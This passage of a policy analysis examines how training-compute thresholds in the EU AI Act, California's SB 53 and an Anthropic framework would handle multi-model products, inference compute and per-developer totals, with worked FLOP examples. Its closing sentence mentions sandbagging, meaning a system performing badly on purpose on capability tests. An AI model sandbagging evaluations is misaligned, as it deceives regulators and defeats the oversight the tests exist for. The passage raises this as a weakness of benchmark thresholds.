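For the smaller example set, this gives 2.52 × 10^25 FLOP, so the product crosses the EU threshold. The larger set comes to 1.54 × 10^26 FLOP, which also crosses California's threshold. The result is the same whether one company trained the models or four did.

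Suppose a travel-booking app uses a speech model to turn a customer's spoken request into text and a language model to find and book the flights. The language model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the speech model took 5 × 10^24. The total is 1.13 × 10^25, which puts the app over the threshold, even though the speech model adds little beyond letting the customer speak instead of type.

A regulator could exclude the speech model by counting only general-purpose models, since the European Commission already treats a model that only transcribes speech as too narrow to count as general-purpose. But a company could then avoid the rule by making its specialists narrow. The exclusion also wouldn't help an app that sends English questions to one language model and Japanese questions to another. If each model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the total would be 1.26 × 10^25, even though no question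 reaches both models.

Another option is to count the largest model in full and the others at a discount:

C_system = C_largest + w × (sum of the others)

The four-model product crosses 10^25 if w is above about 0.2, while the travel app crosses it only if w is above 0.74, so a weight of 0.5 would separate them. But if the app added a translation model and an image model, each the size of the speech model, its total at that weight would be 1.38 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Compute figures can't show whether three extra models make a system more dangerous or just more convenient, and no experiment has established what w should be.

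Erben and colleagues would in effect set w to zero for models that remain separate. In their view, an ensemble is unlikely to have high-impact capabilities if none of its members does. This is reasonable for the systems they describe, which route each request to a suitable model or select the best of several answers. It is less convincing for a system that divides a long task among specialist models, because together they may complete a task that none could finish alone.

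The sum rule would also cover a very large number of products. Suppose 30 models on the market each took between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to train. Any two of them together would exceed the threshold. There are 435 such pairs, and developers could build thousands of products on each.

### What the integrator would have to know

A company that builds a product from other companies' models often can't add up the compute used to train them. Erben and colleagues note that developers rarely report this figure. The company can't inspect the chips behind a closed model it uses online, and many developers also keep their parameter and token counts secret.

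The AI Office could add up the four figures even if the integrator couldn't, because the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to record the computational resources used in training and to give the AI Office their documentation on request. But the integrator might not learn that the rule applied until the AI Office told it. The developer of a narrow speech model might have no such record, because this duty applies only to general-purpose models.

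Even with every figure available, a simple sum can count the same training several times. The four fine-tuned versions of one base model described earlier total 2.64 × 10^25 FLOP if the base is counted four times, but 7.5 × 10^24 if it is counted once. Distillation causes a similar problem. If a teacher uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private data for four students, the EU's method appears to include that compute in each student's total. Adding the four totals gives 4.12 × 10^25 FLOP, but training the students and generating the data took 2.92 × 10^25. To avoid double counting, the integrator would need to know which models each component was built from, including those that generated its training data.

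The set of models can also change while the system is working. An orchestrator might start a task with one model at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and then call a second of the same size, which would take the system over the threshold partway through. If the rule counted only the models a system used, nobody would know the total until afterward. If it counted every model the system *could* use, an agent with access to an open marketplace of models would have an enormous total before it did anything. Either way, regulators would lose the advance warning that makes training compute attractive.

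Finally, the rule would have to make someone responsible for the combined system. The seller of the finished product is the obvious choice, but a seller that is a startup and only connected four models would be poorly placed to carry out the EU's systemic-risk duties. It would have to secure models whose weights it had never held and test models it could reach only through an online service. In a market of agents, there may be no seller. One company's agent can hire a second agent, which hires a third, and the first company may never learn about the third.

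The rule would be much more workable if it covered only general-purpose models that one company trained and sells together in one product. That company knows its own compute figures, how its models are related and which ones the product can call. This version would cover the running example. But the company could avoid the rule by selling the four models separately and publishing free software that lets customers connect them.

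### Adding the compute spent on answers

A rule could instead count how hard a system works on each task. Because inference compute can partly replace training compute, Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose a weighted sum of logarithms that includes both:

C_OOM = a × log(C_tr) + b × log(C_inf)

C_tr is training compute, C_inf is inference compute, and OOM stands for orders of magnitude. With base-10 logarithms, multiplying training compute by ten raises the score by a, and multiplying inference compute by ten raises it by b. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues call the measure "straightforward, albeit imperfect" and give no values for a and b.

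Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can replace 100 times more training compute. If they are right, b is at least two thirds of a and no larger than a.

Suppose a regulator sets both weights to 1, measures inference compute per request, and sets the threshold at a score of 40. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP would reach that score by using 10^15 FLOP on a request. One of the smaller example models, answering alone with 5,000 tokens, uses 7 × 10^14 FLOP and scores 39.6. The four-model product uses 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP to process a million tokens and scores 41.9, even if only the orchestrator's training compute counts. The rule therefore covers the product without adding up the models' training compute.

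However, a single example model that processed a million tokens of hotel reviews would also score 41.9. If the travel app's language model has 70 billion parameters too, it would exceed the threshold after about 11,300 tokens, which a booking agent could use to process a few web pages.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues' own analysis also shows that the same inference compute can improve accuracy by very different amounts, depending on how the system chooses its answers. Suppose a model must answer two yes-or-no questions. On each attempt, it gets the first right more than half the time and the second less than half the time. If it makes enough attempts and a perfect checker picks out the correct answers, it will almost certainly get both right. If the system takes a majority vote instead, more attempts make it *more* likely to get the second question wrong, so its overall accuracy settles at 50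 percent, and no single value of b fits both the checker and the majority vote.

To apply the score, a regulator would have to observe how many tokens a system used, which models processed them and how many attempts it made. It would also need to know which requests belonged to the same task, because otherwise a customer could split a large job into small ones. Cloud companies could supply some of this information. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest that users who need large amounts of inference compute may turn to cloud services, where governments could require identity checks. But they also expect distillation and other efficiency gains to move more inference onto private hardware, where regulators could see much less of it.

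Erben and colleagues consider these techniques outside the scope of a threshold aimed at developers, because customers choose the techniques after a model's release. They accept, however, that a combined measure could be useful in some contexts.

### Counting everything a developer trains

A per-developer rule requires no definition of a system. It adds up the compute that a company and its affiliates used for training over some period, such as a year. Without a time limit, any developer that stayed in business long enough would cross the threshold. The company that trained all four smaller models would have a total of 2.52 × 10^25 FLOP, whether or not it connected them. It also couldn't avoid the rule by showing that it had spread its compute across several models, a defense that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues expect some developers to raise against ordinary thresholds.

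But the rule covers the company that trained the models, which may not be the company that combined them:

| Case | Sum for the system | Compute per developer |
|---|---|---|
| One company trains and connects the four smaller models | 2.52 × 10^25, over | 2.52 × 10^25, over |
| Four companies train one model each, and a fifth connects them | 2.52 × 10^25, over | 6.3 × 10^24 for each developer and almost nothing for the fifth company, under |
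| Two companies train the travel app's models, and a third builds the app | 1.13 × 10^25, over | 6.3 × 10^24, 5 × 10^24 and almost nothing, under |
| One company trains ten unrelated models with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP each and never connects them | No system to count | 1.5 × 10^25, over |

A per-developer rule treats the travel app sensibly but misses an integrator that connects other companies' models. It also covers a company with ten unrelated small models. Covering that company may be acceptable if the duties concern the company as a whole, such as protecting whistleblowers or reporting incidents. Requiring expensive tests of every model would be harder to justify.

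Measuring money instead of operations would have similar effects. At about $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, computing for the four smaller models would have cost about $18 million. Erben and colleagues see little advantage in cost thresholds for classifying individual models, for two reasons. First, computing gets about 1.35 times cheaper each year. At that rate, $7 million would buy about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP after five years, so a fixed dollar threshold would gradually exempt larger models. Second, nobody has settled whether costs such as salaries and experiments should count. This second problem matters less for a per-developer rule, because spending on staff and experiments is also evidence of the size of a company's AI effort.

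### Lowering the threshold

A threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would cover each of the four smaller models separately. But if the company divided the same total compute among six models, each would use 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP and again fall below the threshold. A company can still avoid a lower threshold by using more and smaller models, though this probably makes the system weaker.

In the United States, the main proposal for a lower threshold comes from Anthropic. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic called that law's 10^26 threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warned that it might miss some powerful models. In June 2026 it proposed a threshold ten times lower in its *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the federal government. Anthropic (2026) would apply the rules to developers that meet two conditions:

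- They develop models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- They earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic also accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make more sense.

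A company that has trained only the larger example set, where each model took 3.84 × 10^25 operations, has no duties under SB 53, but the proposal would cover it if it met the revenue or spending condition. The proposal would not cover the developer of the smaller set, whatever its revenue or spending, because none of its models reaches 10^25 operations. It also would not cover an integrator that only connects other companies' models.

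One part of the framework does go beyond individual models. A covered developer would have to publish a report at least every six months on the risks from its models, including every model it serves to outside customers. If the developer had one model above 10^25 FLOP and also sold the four-model product, the report would have to cover the four smaller models too.

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put the framework's ideas into legislative language. Safety advocates criticized the draft for other reasons, including how hard it would be for the government to block a dangerous model. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked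 AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on overriding state laws.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the threshold itself. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Later, on November 30, he argued that small firms and independent developers would bear costs that large laboratories could absorb more easily, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The article reports that leading models are trained with about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

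The revenue and spending condition in Anthropic's framework addresses much of this objection. A startup that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have no duties until it earned $500 million a year from AI or spent $1 billion on research. Sacks would have a much stronger case if the bill dropped that condition. He also has a point when he says "eventually", because computing keeps getting cheaper and more software companies could meet both the compute threshold and the financial condition. But Anthropic's December disclosure about its Claude models weakens the comparison with 10^27.

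Critics also suspect large AI companies of supporting rules that keep out smaller competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in August that the company tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier developers, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Anthropic's framework fits that description better than a compute threshold alone would, since it exempts companies too small to meet the second condition.

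### Pressure to raise the EU threshold

In the EU, where the threshold is already 10^25, the pressure is in the opposite direction. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, report that about 30 publicly available models had crossed it by April 2025, and that two had crossed 10^26. Their forecast for the end of 2028 is much higher:

| Threshold | Estimated models, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90 percent interval |
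|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

For the forecast, Kumar and Manning first projected how much compute the world would use for AI. They combined an estimated growth rate of 3.4 times a year with a historical rate of 6.3 times a year, giving the estimate three times the weight of the historical rate, and got about 4.1 times a year. They then assumed that 40 percent of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the following two years. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 percent of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest.

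The number of regulated models could be higher or lower than the forecast. The forecast includes models that may never reach the EU market and some image and video generators that may not count as general-purpose. But the underlying database lists only notable models, and the forecast leaves out companies that modify existing ones. It also depends on outsiders' estimates of secret training runs, and Anthropic's disclosure shows that such estimates can be too high. If developers keep finding ways to train strong models with less compute, fewer models will cross either threshold than the forecast suggests.

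Erben and colleagues made a shorter-term forecast that was even more uncertain. It ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP across three dates from August 2025 to August 2026. They recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 because the current one would cover too many models, including older ones that probably don't pose systemic risks. Covering 20 models instead of 200 would let a regulator with a small staff examine each one much more carefully.

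They recognize that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since a given capability takes less compute each year. But society may learn to defend itself against a capability that was once dangerous, and a lower threshold would cover many old models. They would therefore use other legal tools when dangerous capabilities spread to smaller models, and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

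That advice is now weaker in one respect, because with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the systemic-risk presumption would no longer cover most of the Claude models released in 2026, although some of them advanced the frontier. A company could also build a product from four models of 9 × 10^25 FLOP each without triggering the presumption. The Commission could still designate individual models, but it would first have to identify them.

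A relative threshold could keep the number of covered models steady. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. However, a model with unchanged capabilities could then fall outside the rule because a competitor had trained a larger one. Erben and colleagues add that developers would find it harder to plan, and that leading companies might time their disclosures to influence the threshold. The effect on composite systems would be perverse, since each new largest training run would let companies combine larger models without crossing the threshold.

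### A cheap first filter and Hooker's objection

Defenders of compute thresholds don't claim that the thresholds measure danger precisely. Heim and Koessler argue for using them as an easy first filter, followed by other tests. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, who want to count inference compute too, still regard compute as a reasonable proxy for capability because regulators can measure and detect it, governments can deny access to it, and only a few companies make the chips. They compare its role to that of uranium enrichment in controlling nuclear weapons.

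In a 2024 critique, the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that compute thresholds oversimplify the problem and may not reduce real risks. As Erben and colleagues summarize her case, the relationship between compute and capability is becoming less predictable, and small models often outperform larger ones. Training-compute thresholds miss the effects of better data and optimization techniques. Neither the 10^25 nor the 10^26 threshold has a clear scientific justification, the rules don't specify how to count compute for some newer techniques, and fixed thresholds soon go out of date.

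Erben and colleagues answer some of this well. A regulator that wants to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models only needs a threshold that selects about the right group, even if the number has no deep scientific meaning. It can require two separate estimates to handle disputes over measurement, and it can review the threshold continuously.

Their answer to the central objection is less satisfactory. They reply that if a small model poses a systemic risk, the Commission can designate it without lowering the threshold. This is true, but something other than compute then has to identify the model. They also say that threshold adjustments should reflect gains from better data, which would normally call for a decrease, yet they recommend a tenfold increase.

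Their own evidence supports Hooker too. They report that compute correlates only weakly with performance averaged over many tasks, and doesn't reliably predict performance on any particular one. In one experiment they cite, a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45 to 68 percent on school mathematics problems after extra training that used about 2 percent as much compute as its original training. Many of the dangers that regulators care about, such as help with biological weapons, depend on particular skills rather than average performance.

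The first-filter argument works well when a threshold covers too much. The developer of a harmless model above the line has to do some paperwork and tests, and a closer look can then clear the model. The argument is much weaker when the threshold covers too little, because nobody looks closely at a system that falls below it, as the four-model product does under the EU's present rule. Adding up the product's components would solve this problem, but it would also bring the travel app and many similar products to the AI Office, which would lose the short list that made the filter useful.

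Thresholds based on benchmark scores could catch systems that a compute threshold misses. Erben and colleagues discuss such thresholds, which measure capability directly and could use a varied set of tests. A regulator could run those tests on the whole four-model product without knowing how much compute went into any of its parts. But the results would come only after the developer had built the system, and they can change with the wording of a prompt. A developer could also make its system perform badly on purpose (sandbagging) or submit a different version from the one it sells.
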